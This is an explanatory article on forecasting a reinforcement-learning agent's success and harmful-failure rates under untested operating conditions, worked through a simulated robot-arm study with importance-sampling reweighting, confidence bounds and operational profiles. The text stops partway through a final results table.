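# Predicting how a reinforcement-learning agent will perform in conditions it was not tested in

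## The prediction problem and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and penalties, and learns to favour the actions that bring more reward. Engineers usually test the trained agent under one set of conditions and use it under another. For example, a warehouse robot may pass its trials on a clear test floor and then start work on a crowded one. Trials on the crowded floor would show how well it performs there, but they can be costly or dangerous, and sometimes the new conditions do not exist yet. Performance prediction means estimating how well the agent will perform in the new conditions, using the tests already done and whatever people know about those conditions.

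In *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019) studied this problem, which they believed nobody had addressed before. Their task, in which a simulated robot arm must get past a moving obstacle to reach a goal, is simple enough to illustrate the basic terms.

### A robot arm and a moving obstacle

The arm starts at 0 inches and has to reach a goal somewhere between 0 and 50 inches out. An obstacle crosses its path from right to left, with its lower edge 25 inches from the robot's base. Once a second, for 100 seconds, the arm takes one of two *actions*, moving 5 inches forward or 5 inches back. Before each move, a small neural network receives the position of the arm, the position and speed of the obstacle, and the goal, all slightly blurred by simulated sensor noise. This input is the *observation*. It can leave out things that matter, and here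 it contains no clock. The *state* is the full condition of the arm and its surroundings at a given moment. The *policy* is the trained rule that turns an observation into an action.

*Reward* is the number the agent receives after each action. O'Brien and colleagues set it at 30 points for reaching the goal and −50 for hitting the obstacle, with smaller sums to guide the arm in between. Until it reaches the goal, the arm gains 5 points for moving towards it and loses 5 for moving away. Until the obstacle has passed, the arm gains 2 points for each second below the obstacle and loses 2 for each second in its path. The *return* is the total reward from one attempt, usually with later rewards discounted:

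$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a 30-point reward that arrives ten steps after the first step adds about 10.5 points to the return.

An agent can earn a positive return without succeeding. An arm that shuttled back and forth below a very slow obstacle would gain 5 points, lose 5, and gain 2 more every second, so its return would be positive even though it never reached a distant goal. Anyone making a forecast therefore has to state whether it is for return or success.

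A *scenario* is one full setting of the environment and goal, in which the agent makes one attempt. Three numbers define a scenario for the arm: the speed of the obstacle (0 to 10 inches per second), the time it starts to move (0 to 10 seconds) and the position of the goal. O'Brien and colleagues classify outcomes by their consequences. An attempt is a success if the arm reaches the goal without a collision, and a *task failure* if it doesn't reach the goal but hits nothing. Any collision makes the attempt a *harmful failure*, even if the arm reaches the goal. The rates of the three outcomes add up to 1, so a forecast of the success rate also gives the total failure rate, but not how it divides between task failures and harmful failures.

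### The problem in symbols

Let π be a fixed policy, one that no longer learns. Let $x$ be a scenario and let $S(x)$ equal 1 if π succeeds in it and 0 otherwise. The testing conditions are a probability distribution $P_\tau$ over scenarios, from which the testers drew $N$ scenarios $x_1, \dots, x_N$. The operating conditions are another distribution, $P_O$. The forecaster has the policy, the test results $S(x_1), \dots, S(x_N)$ and some description of $P_O$, and wants

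$$D_O(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_O}[S(x)] = \sum_x p_O(x)\, S(x),$$

the success rate over scenarios drawn from the operating conditions, without a single attempt there. (For continuous quantities such as speed, an integral replaces the sum.) Putting the return $G(x)$ in place of $S(x)$ gives the expected return. Where noise or some unrecorded property of the scenario makes the same $x$ end well on one attempt and badly on the next, $S(x)$ becomes a probability of success and the formula stands.

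The difficulty of the problem depends a good deal on what "some description" contains. O'Brien and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows both distributions and that both cover the same set of scenarios. The forecaster can learn these distributions without running the agent. In their example of a vision network tested in Palo Alto and to be deployed in Seattle, weather records could supply the frequencies of rain and sun. In other applications, the description may be only a few hundred unlabelled camera images from the new site or a simulator built to resemble it.

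### Two meanings of "far from testing"

Operating conditions can differ greatly from the tests even when every scenario in them could have appeared in the tests. If testers draw the obstacle's speed evenly from 0 to 10 inches per second, about one obstacle in ten moves slower than 1 inch per second. In a workshop where nine in ten move that slowly, every speed is still within the tested range, but the arm's success rate may collapse if it handles slow obstacles badly. An obstacle moving at 15 inches per second is outside that range, so it could not appear in the tests no matter how many were run.

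The *support* of a distribution is the set of scenarios it can produce. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) separates changes in frequencies from changes in support and lists the ways two supports can relate. The paper is about supervised classifiers, networks that learn from labelled examples, but the list also applies to test and operating conditions. If the two supports coincide, or the test support contains the operating support, every scenario that will occur in use could have occurred in testing, and only the frequencies need correcting. If the operating support is wider, or the two only partly overlap, some scenarios in use have no test results. Fang and colleagues also note that the usual statistical tests for whether two samples come from the same distribution report a difference for both kinds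 of change, so a positive result does not show whether the support has changed.

Support is the set of conditions that the tests could have produced, which may not fill the whole range between their limits. Much of the field works with something closer to a range. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses "interpolation" when all the evaluation settings fall within the limits of the training settings, and "extrapolation" when they all fall outside. But if tests cover speeds of 0 to 4 and 6 to 10 inches per second, a speed of 5 is within the limits and outside the support. Combinations can also be missing. Tests that pair slow obstacles with distant goals, and fast obstacles with near goals, cover every speed and every goal but never a fast obstacle with a distant goal. Even a scenario inside the support may be so rare that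 it never appeared in the tests that anyone ran.

### Five things that can change

Frequencies and support describe how far the new conditions lie from the old. They do not locate the change. For that, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, break one step of interaction into its parts. The environment is in state $s$, the agent receives observation $o$ and takes action $a$, the environment moves to a new state $s'$, and a reward $r$ follows. The joint probability of all this factorises as

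$$p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s)\, p(o \mid s)\, p(a \mid s, o)\, p(s' \mid s, a)\, p(r \mid s, a, s').$$

Each factor has its own source, and a distribution shift requires at least one source to change. For the arm, a new mix of goals or obstacle speeds at the start of an attempt changes the *initial state*. A misaligned position sensor changes the *observation*. Running the network on a cheaper chip with coarser arithmetic changes the *policy implementation*, even though the trained parameters stay the same. An obstacle that begins to swerve, or a motor that moves the arm 4 inches when commanded to move it 5, changes the *transition dynamics*. A heavier penalty for collisions changes the *reward*. This does not affect a fixed policy's behaviour or success rate, so it matters only to a forecast of return.

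Looking at the agent's inputs is not always enough to notice a shift. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and sees its true side through a camera. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera shows a mirror image. The agent's first image shows "left" 70% of the time in both periods, so those images cannot reveal the change. The change becomes detectable only when the agent moves, because the camera then shows its movements mirrored.

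Wibowo and colleagues tested whether methods that cope with one kind of change also cope with the others. They used three standard learning methods to train agents in a Gridworld, a board of 30 by 30 cells with ten obstacles and one target. DQN learns from a store of past experience to estimate how much reward each action will bring, while A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly from its most recent attempts. After episode 250 of 400, the experimenters changed one component, and the agents went on learning. The table gives mean scores over five runs. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and combines success before and after the change, success at the end, and the speed and extent of the recovery.

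| Component | Change after episode 250 | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Agent starts on the right side instead of the bottom | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Observation | View shifts by one cell in both directions | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Policy implementation | Network outputs rounded before the choice of action | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Transition dynamics | Obstacles move one cell per step instead of standing still | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
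| Reward | Smaller rewards for obstacle and target, larger cost per move | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

DQN performs best by a wide margin when the obstacles start to move, but worst when the starting side changes. PPO leads under the shifted view but trails when the obstacles move. Testing only one of these changes would therefore have favored an algorithm that ranks lower under another. However, the scores varied widely between runs, and Wibowo and colleagues note that several of the differences are small relative to that variation. For example, the three figures for policy implementation are nearly equal.

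A more basic problem for prediction is that the scores describe agents that kept learning, so they combine the damage done by the change with how well the agents recovered from it. Wibowo and colleagues separately report the effect before any learning from the new conditions, and it never exceeds 0.02 in size. But the success rate they track is an average over the preceding 50 episodes, which a single episode can shift by at most 0.02, so the reported effect could hardly have been larger. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that evidence that a learning method handles one kind of change is weak evidence about another kind. It does not show how a frozen policy would have performed in the same five situations.

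### Neighbouring tasks

Most research on new conditions tries to make agents better at handling them. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reviews work on agents that must perform in unfamiliar environments without further training. The survey centres on the expected return over a distribution of scenarios (which it calls "contexts"), as defined above, but the aim is to produce a policy that maximises this return. In Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels, researchers typically train an agent on 200 levels and then measure its score by running it on the full range of levels. Many papers report the "generalisation gap", which is training return minus test return, and measuring it also requires running the agent in both the training and test conditions. The gap alone is a poor guide to performance, since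 a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero.

Training a policy to be robust does not reveal how often it will still fail, and a bad policy can be very easy to forecast. Domain adaptation, style transfer and few-shot learning all aim to improve performance in new conditions, but O'Brien and colleagues argue that none of them predicts it. Kirk and colleagues warn that one can easily construct collections of environments in which the new ones have no useful relation to the old, so success in new environments always depends on a further assumption about how the two are connected. A forecast must also depend on such an assumption, because it is based only on results from the old environments.

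An anomaly detector is a program that flags inputs unlike those seen in normal conditions. Each flag concerns a single moment, and the policy may handle an unfamiliar input perfectly well. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other physical systems, makes a related distinction between predictive assessment, which estimates a policy's outcomes without running the hardware, and runtime failure prediction, which guides interventions during an attempt. Stress tests such as RL-ViGen and Robust Gymnasium, which Wibowo and colleagues also draw on, apply a shift and measure the loss in performance. Forecasters can use the results as data, but each measurement concerns conditions in which somebody has already run the agent.

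Among related fields, off-policy evaluation has the most similar goal. It estimates the return of one policy from data that another policy collected, so in its basic form the policy changes while the environment stays the same. Much of the vocabulary for judging forecasts comes from that field.

### How to score a prediction

Suppose someone predicts the success rate in several cases, which may be several operating conditions for one policy or several policies in one set of conditions, and later observes the true rates. *Absolute error* is the size of the difference between the predicted and observed rates, averaged over the cases. *Bias* is the average of the predicted rate minus the observed rate, so overestimates and underestimates cancel. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses bias to check whether a learned simulator overestimates the success rates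 of the surgical robot policies run in it.

*Linear correlation*, or Pearson's $r$, measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when one plots predictions against observations. It runs from −1 to 1. *Rank correlation*, usually Spearman's ρ, ignores the values and compares only the two orderings. If $d_i$ is the difference between the predicted and the observed rank of case $i$, and no two cases tie, then for $N$ cases

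$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{N(N^2 - 1)}.$$

The following success rates, in per cent, are invented. Forecast A is 20 points too high in every case. Forecast B alternates between 20 points too high and 20 too low.

| | Observed | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Case 2 | 45 | 65 | 25 |
| Case 3 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Case 4 | 75 | 95 | 55 |
| Mean absolute error | | 20 | 20 |
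| Bias | | +20 | 0 |
| Linear correlation | | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Rank correlation | | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Both correlations are perfect for forecast A because the calculation first subtracts each column's mean. The observed rates average 52.5 and the forecasts 72.5, but both columns deviate from their averages by the same amounts, −22.5, −7.5, 7.5 and 22.5. Subtracting the means therefore removes the 20-point gap between forecast and observation. In case 4, the forecast implies one failure in twenty attempts, but the agent fails in one of four.

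Whether this matters depends on the decision. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that choosing among policies requires only their relative values, while deployment may require an absolute figure to assess the cost and danger. Real forecasts do show the pattern of forecast A, sometimes with the sign reversed. *DREAM* (2026) compared robot policies trained on human demonstrations in a reconstructed simulation and on the real robot. With one exception, simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low, but the comparison between policies still held. Such forecasts are good enough for picking the best policy but a poor basis for promising a customer a failure rate.

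Correlations can mislead even when they are used only for ranking. Their sign matters. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), a study of five lines of robot policies trained by imitation, error on held-out demonstrations had a rank correlation (ρ) of +0.90 with success on the robot. Lower error went with worse results, and choosing the policy with the lowest error would have meant choosing one that succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. Correlations are also unstable when there are few cases. With four cases, swapping two neighbours takes ρ from 1 to 0.8, and *H2RBench* (2026) pools its results across tasks because each task has only four methods to rank. Finally, a correlation measured under one kind of change may not hold under another. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports that one simulator, VLA-Arena, put five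 robot policies in exactly the right order when the experimenters altered the wording of the instructions (ρ = 1), but in an order unrelated to the real one when they altered the visual appearance of the scene (ρ = 0). For a single policy in a single set of operating conditions, there is no correlation to compute, so a prediction can be judged only by its error.

A careful forecaster gives a range as well as a number. *Interval coverage* is the share of these ranges that contain the true rate. Ranges advertised as 95% intervals should contain it about 95 times in 100. If forecast A came with a margin of 10 points either way, none of its four ranges would contain the true rate, an error that the correlations do not show. Coverage means little without the width of the ranges, because a range from 0 to 100% always contains the true rate.

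The observed success rate used to score a forecast is itself an estimate. Zbinden and colleagues ran each surgical policy ten times per task on the real robot. With ten independent attempts and a true success rate of 50%, the observed rate has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so a forecast that matches the true rate exactly can still differ from the observed rate by 10 points. With a hundred attempts, the standard error falls to 5 points.

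## Reweighting test results to match the operating conditions

The results of old tests can yield a forecast for new conditions if the forecaster averages them again with different weights. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a simple example with an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Neither figure is right for Germany, which has about three dogs for every four cats. But either tester could have found the right figure by weighting the two recognition rates by the German proportions:

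$$\tfrac{3}{7} \times 85\% + \tfrac{4}{7} \times 95\% \approx 90.7\%.$$

Reweighting the results requires no new tests, only the proportion of dogs to cats, which anyone can look up. O'Brien and colleagues take the same weighted average for a reinforcement-learning agent, using scenarios instead of animals.

### ML Dependability

They call $D_O(\pi)$, the probability that a policy succeeds under specified operating conditions, *ML Dependability*. *Task Undependability*, $U_O^T(\pi)$, is the probability of a task failure, and *Harmful Undependability*, $U_O^H(\pi)$, is the probability of a harmful failure.

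If only a few scenarios were possible, testers could run every one of them and calculate $D_O(\pi)$ exactly. Speeds and distances vary continuously, however, so O'Brien and colleagues divide the scenario space into $D$ cells, $r_1, \dots, r_D$, that cover it without overlapping. For the robot arm, one cell might hold all the scenarios with an obstacle speed of 2 to 3 inches per second, a start time of 4 to 5 seconds and a goal 30 to 35 inches out. The forecaster sorts the tests into cells and works out the success rate in each cell. The forecast is the sum of these rates, each multiplied by the probability of its cell in the operating conditions:

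$$D_O(\pi) \approx \sum_{d=1}^{D} p_O(r_d)\, \frac{1}{N_d} \sum_{i=1}^{N_d} S(x_i^d).$$

Here $N_d$ is the number of tests in cell $d$, $x_i^d$ is the $i$-th test, and $p_O(r_d)$ is the probability that an operating scenario falls in that cell. Counting task failures or harmful failures instead of successes gives the other two measures.

O'Brien and colleagues assume that the policy is fixed and deterministic, so the same input always produces the same action. They also assume that each scenario is *fully observed*, meaning that the numbers that make it up include everything that affects the outcome. The forecaster must know the testing and operating distributions, and both must cover the same space of scenarios. Finally, every cell must contain at least one test, since an empty cell has no success rate to put into the formula.

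Full observation is the hardest of these assumptions to satisfy outside a simulation. If the floor is more slippery in use than in testing and nobody recorded its friction, the success rates inside the cells change, and no weighting of the old rates can correct for that. O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues (2021) address the choice of features in a later paper on a pedestrian detector, *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains*. Knowing the testing distribution matters less than the list of assumptions suggests, because the formula uses the counts $N_d$ instead.

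The arm doesn't quite satisfy the assumptions. Full observation implies exactly one outcome per scenario, but with simulated sensor noise, a scenario near the edge of failure could succeed on one run and fail on the next. The cell averages then estimate probabilities of success, and the formula still works as long as the sensors are as noisy in use as in the simulation.

### The robot-arm experiment

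The policy was a small neural network with two linear layers, trained by Q-learning, the method behind DQN. It picked the action with the highest estimated future reward. After training, O'Brien and colleagues ran it in 100,000 test scenarios, drawing the obstacle's speed, its start time and the goal evenly from their full ranges. The arm succeeded in 90.35% of the scenarios, while 4.18% were task failures and 5.47% were harmful failures.

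All the task failures had an obstacle speed of 0.80 inches per second or less. The network had learned to wait for the obstacle to pass before moving beyond it, and with a very slow obstacle the 100 seconds ran out first. The arm had plenty of time to reach the goal before the obstacle arrived, but the network had no clock input and never learned to use that time. All the harmful failures had a goal at least 38.47 inches out. In most of these, the arm also had time to avoid the obstacle and still reach the goal, but the network timed its approach badly.

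For the forecasts, O'Brien and colleagues divided each of the three ranges into ten equal parts. This gave 1,000 cells, each 1 inch per second by 1 second by 5 inches, with about 100 tests per cell on average. They then defined four operating conditions. In all of them, the start time stayed evenly distributed between 0 and 10 seconds.

| Conditions | Obstacle speed (inches per second) | Goal (inches) |
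|---|---|---|
| Testing | Even, 0 to 10 | Even, 0 to 50 |
| Operating 1 | Even, 0 to 10 | Even, 0 to 30 |
| Operating 2 | Even, 0 to 10 | Even, 30 to 50 |
| Operating 3 | Gaussian, mean 3, standard deviation 2 | Even, 30 to 50 |
| Operating 4 | Gaussian, mean 3, standard deviation 2 | Gaussian, mean 35, standard deviation 10 |

A Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, has no upper or lower limit, so O'Brien and colleagues moved any value outside the permitted range to the nearest end of it. To check the forecasts, they ran 100,000 new simulations in each of the four conditions. All twelve forecasts, three rates per condition, came within 2 percentage points of the observed rates. They were less accurate when the conditions involved Gaussian distributions.

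The check shows that the arithmetic works and that the cells were small enough for these conditions. It is an easy test of the assumptions, because the new scenarios came from the same simulator, with the same sensor noise, and from distributions the experimenters had specified themselves. In a factory, the forecaster would have to estimate those distributions, and the factory might differ from the test site in ways the recorded variables don't measure.

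### One forecast by hand

The harmful failure rate in operating conditions 2 takes a single division. The goals there lie between 30 and 50 inches. About 40% of the test scenarios had goals in that range, and because every harmful failure had a goal of at least 38.47 inches, they included all of the harmful failures. The start times and speeds have the same distribution as in testing, so the forecast is

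$$U_O^H(\pi) \approx \frac{5.47\%}{0.4} \approx 13.7\%.$$

The 100,000 tests included about 5,470 collisions, all of them among the roughly 40,000 tests with goals beyond 30 inches. The forecast for operating conditions 1, where no goal is farther than 30 inches, is therefore zero. Using the test rate of 5.47% as the forecast for both sets of operating conditions would have been about 5.5 points too high for the first and about 8 points too low for the second.

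### Errors inside a cell

That calculation works because 30 inches is both the limit of the operating range and the edge of a cell. Suppose instead that the goals in use lie between 35 and 38 inches. No collisions occurred in tests with goals closer than 38.47 inches, so the right forecast is zero. But these goals fall in the cells for 35 to 40 inches, which also contain the collisions from tests with goals between 38.47 and 40 inches. The cell method averages over the whole cell, so it wrongly predicts some harm. If collisions were equally common at every goal distance beyond 38.47 inches, the forecast would be about 7%.

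The general form of the error is

$$\sum_{d} p_O(r_d) \left( \bar{S}_\tau(r_d) - \bar{S}_O(r_d) \right),$$

where $\bar{S}_\tau(r_d)$ is the success rate in the cell when scenarios occur as often as they did in testing, and $\bar{S}_O(r_d)$ is the success rate when they occur as often as they do in use. A cell adds nothing to the error if the scenarios inside it are distributed the same way in testing and in use. This holds for operating conditions 1 and 2, which only remove whole layers of cells. A cell also adds nothing if the policy succeeds equally often everywhere in it. Wiesbrock takes this as the rule for when to stop dividing, under the name "uniformity hypothesis": keep refining the cells until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one. He concedes that it is hardly possible to do this systematically with realistic resources.

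The Gaussian conditions are harder because they change how speeds are distributed within cells. With a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, about 6.7% of speeds fall below zero, and O'Brien and colleagues set these to zero. The cells for speeds of 0 to 1 hold about 15.9% of the operating scenarios, so the obstacle never moves in roughly two in five of those scenarios, whereas in testing the speeds in these cells were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

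Suppose that for goals beyond 30 inches, obstacles moving at 0.80 inches per second or less always cause task failure and faster ones never do. Then 80% of the tests in these cells end in task failure, and the forecast for operating conditions 3 is 0.8 × 15.9%, or 12.7%. The true rate is the probability of a speed of 0.80 or less, which is 13.6%, so the forecast is 0.9 percentage points too low. Cells half as wide would reduce the error to about 0.2 points, consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' remark that finer cells would give better forecasts. Operating conditions 4 have the same problem twice, because another 6.7% of scenarios have a goal of exactly 50 inches.

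But finer cells contain fewer tests. Dividing each range into 100 parts instead of ten would produce a million cells, and 100,000 tests would leave at least nine in ten of them empty. Adding features has the same effect, since six features with ten parts each also make a million cells. Wiesbrock recommends the finest practical division, which makes sense for his main purpose of drawing new tests from a model of the operating conditions. Someone who has only old tests cannot divide the ranges as finely.

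An easier remedy is to put the edge of a cell at the failure boundary, 38.47 inches in this case. But that number is only the shortest goal distance at which a collision occurred in 100,000 tests, so the true boundary may be somewhat closer.

### Reweighting as importance sampling

Statisticians know this kind of reweighting as *importance sampling*: draw samples from one distribution, then weight them so that their average estimates an average over another. The derivation multiplies and divides by the testing probability:

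$$D_O(\pi) = \sum_x p_O(x)\, S(x) = \sum_x p_\tau(x)\, \frac{p_O(x)}{p_\tau(x)}\, S(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_\tau}[\,w(x)\, S(x)\,], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_O(x)}{p_\tau(x)}.$$

The last expression is an average over the testing conditions, so the test results can estimate it:

$$\hat{D}_O = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\, S(x_i).$$

The weight $w(x)$ is how many times more common scenario $x$ is in use than in testing. The cell formula of O'Brien and colleagues is the special case in which every test in cell $d$ has the weight $p_O(r_d) / (N_d / N)$, the cell's probability in use divided by its share of the tests. Off-policy evaluation uses the same kind of weighting to correct for a change of policy rather than a change of scenarios.

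Weighting each scenario individually avoids the error within cells. When goals are spread evenly between 35 and 38 inches, each test in that range gets a weight of 50/3 and every other test gets zero. About 6,000 tests then count towards the forecast. None of them ended in a collision, so the forecast collision rate is zero, which is correct.

This works only if the testing distribution gives some probability to everything that can happen in use. *Monte Carlo* (Owen, 2018) states the condition as $q(x) > 0$ wherever $p(x) > 0$, where $q$ is the distribution that supplies the samples and $p$ is the one of interest. Strictly speaking, the Gaussian conditions break this rule. A speed drawn uniformly between 0 and 10 has zero probability of being exactly 0, yet 6.7% of the speeds in use are exactly 0, so no finite weight exists for that speed. The cells avoid this problem by grouping stationary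 obstacles with all others slower than 1 inch per second, but this causes the error described above.

### How many tests really count

Unequal weights waste data. The *effective sample size* is the approximate number of tests, run directly in the operating conditions, that would give an equally precise estimate:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left( \sum_i w_i \right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size $N_{\text{eff}}$ equals $N$ when all the weights are equal and falls towards 1 as the weight becomes concentrated on a single test. In operating conditions 2, about 40,000 tests have a weight of 2.5 and the rest have a weight of zero, so $N_{\text{eff}}$ is about 40,000. The cell weights give an $N_{\text{eff}}$ of about 60,000 for operating conditions 1, 26,000 for conditions 3 and 42,000 for conditions 4.

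With 26,000 effective tests, sampling noise rarely exceeds about 0.6 percentage points, so an error close to 2 points in the experiment would have to come mainly from the use of cells. Conditions 4, which O'Brien and colleagues considered the hardest to predict, are difficult because of the clipped values and the uneven distribution inside the cells. The effective sample size doesn't explain the difficulty, since it is larger there than in conditions 2 or 3.

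Reweighting for other shifts can leave a very small effective sample, even when every scenario in use could have occurred in testing. Suppose speeds follow bell curves of the same width in testing and in use, and only the average differs. A shift of one standard deviation reduces the effective sample size to about 37% of the number of tests, a shift of two reduces it to less than 2%, and a shift of three reduces it to about one in 8,000. To estimate the chance that a software project would take more than 70 days, Owen simulated 10,000 projects with much longer task times than expected and reweighted them to the expected times. The effective sample size was 4.9, and one simulated project carried 43% of the total weight.

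*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) points out that the formula uses only the weights and ignores the outcome, so the same weights may work well for one estimate and very badly for another. For example, suppose that ten of 10,000 tests fall in a cell that makes up 10% of the operating conditions. The effective sample size is 925. If 5% of operating scenarios end in failure, this sample size implies a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. But if all those failures lie in the thinly tested cell, where half the scenarios then fail, the true standard error is about 1.6 points. If they are spread evenly over the well-tested cells, it is 0.2 points. A forecast of success may therefore be much more precise than a forecast of harm from the same tests and weights.

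### Confidence intervals

O'Brien and colleagues give no margins of error and leave confidence intervals to future work. The usual formula for a weighted average of independent groups provides one. Let $\hat{s}_d$ be the observed rate of success, or of either kind of failure, in cell $d$. The standard error of the forecast is approximately

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{ \sum_{d} p_O(r_d)^2\, \frac{\hat{s}_d (1 - \hat{s}_d)}{N_d} },$$

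and the forecast plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a 95% interval. Unlike the effective sample size, this formula takes account of where the failures occur. For the harmful failure rate in operating conditions 2, treating the 40,000 relevant tests as one group already gives a narrow interval, from 13.3% to 14.0%. The interval covers only the luck of the draw in testing. It does not allow for errors inside cells or for a mistaken operating distribution, and more tests of the same kind would shrink the interval without reducing either.

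The formula understates the uncertainty when no failure has occurred. For goals of 0 to 30 inches, every $\hat{s}_d$ for harmful failure is zero, so the standard error is also zero, even though 60,000 tests cannot prove that a collision is impossible. Engineers who assess nuclear protection systems often face this situation because they correct the software and restart the tests after any failure. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives an upper limit on the probability of failure for this case when the mix of situations in use differs from the mix in testing.

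They start from the unknown failure probability $q_i$ in each class of situations, where $n_i$ tests have produced no failure. The probability of such a clean record is the product of the terms $(1 - q_i)^{n_i}$. For a 95% limit, they keep every combination of failure probabilities that gives the clean record a chance of at least α = 0.05, and then look for the combination with the highest overall failure rate in use, $\sum_i p_i q_i$. A slight simplification turns the condition into $\sum_i n_i q_i \le \ln(1/\alpha)$, which acts like a fixed budget of possible failures. The worst case spends the whole budget on the class that is most common in use relative to its number of tests, so the limit is

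$$\max_i \left( \frac{p_i}{n_i} \right) \ln \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

For 95% confidence, $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is about 3. If the 60,000 tests of the arm with goals of up to 30 inches were spread equally over their cells, we could say with 95% confidence that the harmful failure rate in operating conditions 1 is below about 0.005%, which is more useful than a forecast of zero.

The limit can rise steeply if a class with few tests becomes more common in use. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, 3,000 tests without failure include only six of one class. When the mix in use matches the tests, the 95% limit is about 0.1%. If that class rises from 0.2% to 10.2% of the situations in use, the limit becomes 5.1%. (This figure comes from a cautious simplification, and an exact calculation gives 4.0%.) Adding 300 tests of this class lowers the limit to 0.22%. Wiesbrock warns that reweighting old test results also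 changes their significance levels, so a test set that was large enough for its original purpose may be too small for the new one.

### Operational profiles

The idea behind the weights long predates modern neural networks. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) defines a system's *operational profile* as a numerical description of how people will use it. In a presentation, Musa (1999) gives part of the profile of a telephone service, in which 18% of operations handle an answered voice call without a pager, 17% an unanswered one, and 15% a fax. The encyclopedia article *Software Reliability Theory* explains that when a program has too many operations to list, engineers group its inputs into domains. These domains serve the same purpose as the cells for the arm.

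Reliability engineers also knew that a test result applies only to the operational profile used in the tests. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, adjusted reliability limits to a new profile according to how often each segment of the program's code would run. This method is little help with a network like the arm's, which performs the same calculations for every input. Bishop and Povyakalo's later formula, which uses classes of situations, applies directly. Their overall failure rate, $\sum_i p_i q_i$, is the weighted average that O'Brien and colleagues arrived at three years later. So the claim that nobody had addressed the problem is true at most for trained networks. O'Brien and colleagues' contribution was to apply the average to a learned policy, separate harmful failures from harmless ones, and check the forecasts against 400,000 new runs.

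Work on learned components has taken the same approach, mostly with supervised classifiers. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) divides a two-dimensional input space into 250 by 250 cells, estimates the operating probability and failure rate of each, and combines these estimates into a result that includes the uncertainty in both. The cells must be small enough that all inputs in a cell have the same correct label. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) notes that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions and suggests testing only enough of the most probable cells to cover most of the operating profile. This is reasonable for estimating an average success rate but risky for harmful failures, because the worst outcomes may be in rare cells.

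An operational profile can also change after deployment. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) monitors the profile and recalculates the risk when the profile shifts. Each class adds to the risk its operating probability multiplied by $1/(2 + t)$, where $t$ is the number of tests in the class. A class with no tests therefore counts as having a 50% chance of failure.

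Estimating the profile can be harder than running the tests, because the formula needs the probability of every combination of features. Suppose 10% of obstacles are slow, 40% of goals are distant, and the arm fails only when a slow obstacle and a distant goal occur together. If obstacle speed and goal distance are independent, the failure rate is 4%. If every slow obstacle comes with a distant goal, it is 10%, and if none does, it is zero. Separate records of speeds and goals would be the same in all three cases. This problem did not arise in the arm experiment, because the features varied independently in all four conditions. Wiesbrock proposes that engineers specify how often each feature value occurs and describe the dependencies between features as functions. Algorithms then use these to calculate the probabilities of the combinations. He demonstrates the approach on automatic train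 operation.

A mistake in the profile can make the forecast wrong. If the true profile has five percentage points more probability in cells where the policy always fails, and five fewer in cells where it always succeeds, the forecast success rate is five points too high. Shifting probability between cells with equal success rates doesn't change the forecast. Measuring the operating probabilities carefully therefore matters most where the test results change sharply from one cell to the next, which for the arm means slow obstacles and distant goals.

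A correct average can hide a high failure rate in one group. Wiesbrock imagines a system for detecting people on railway tracks that is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and one in 50 million people with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, although the system misses people with dark skin twice as often as the limit allows. The forecaster can detect this from the same test results by treating each group as a separate set of operating conditions and calculating its failure rate.

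### The Safety Function

The map of test results can also suggest how to prevent failures. Every collision occurred with a goal at least 38.47 inches out, so O'Brien and colleagues put a rule, which they call a *Safety Function*, in front of the network. Whenever the goal was more than 37.97 inches out, half an inch below that threshold, the rule gave the network a goal of 37.97 inches instead. The arm still had to reach the real goal to succeed, and it often could, because the network keeps moving the arm until the 100 seconds are over and tends to push it as far forward as possible.

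They tested the combined system on 100,000 new scenarios from the testing conditions:

| | Network alone | With Safety Function |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 90.35% | 95.19% |
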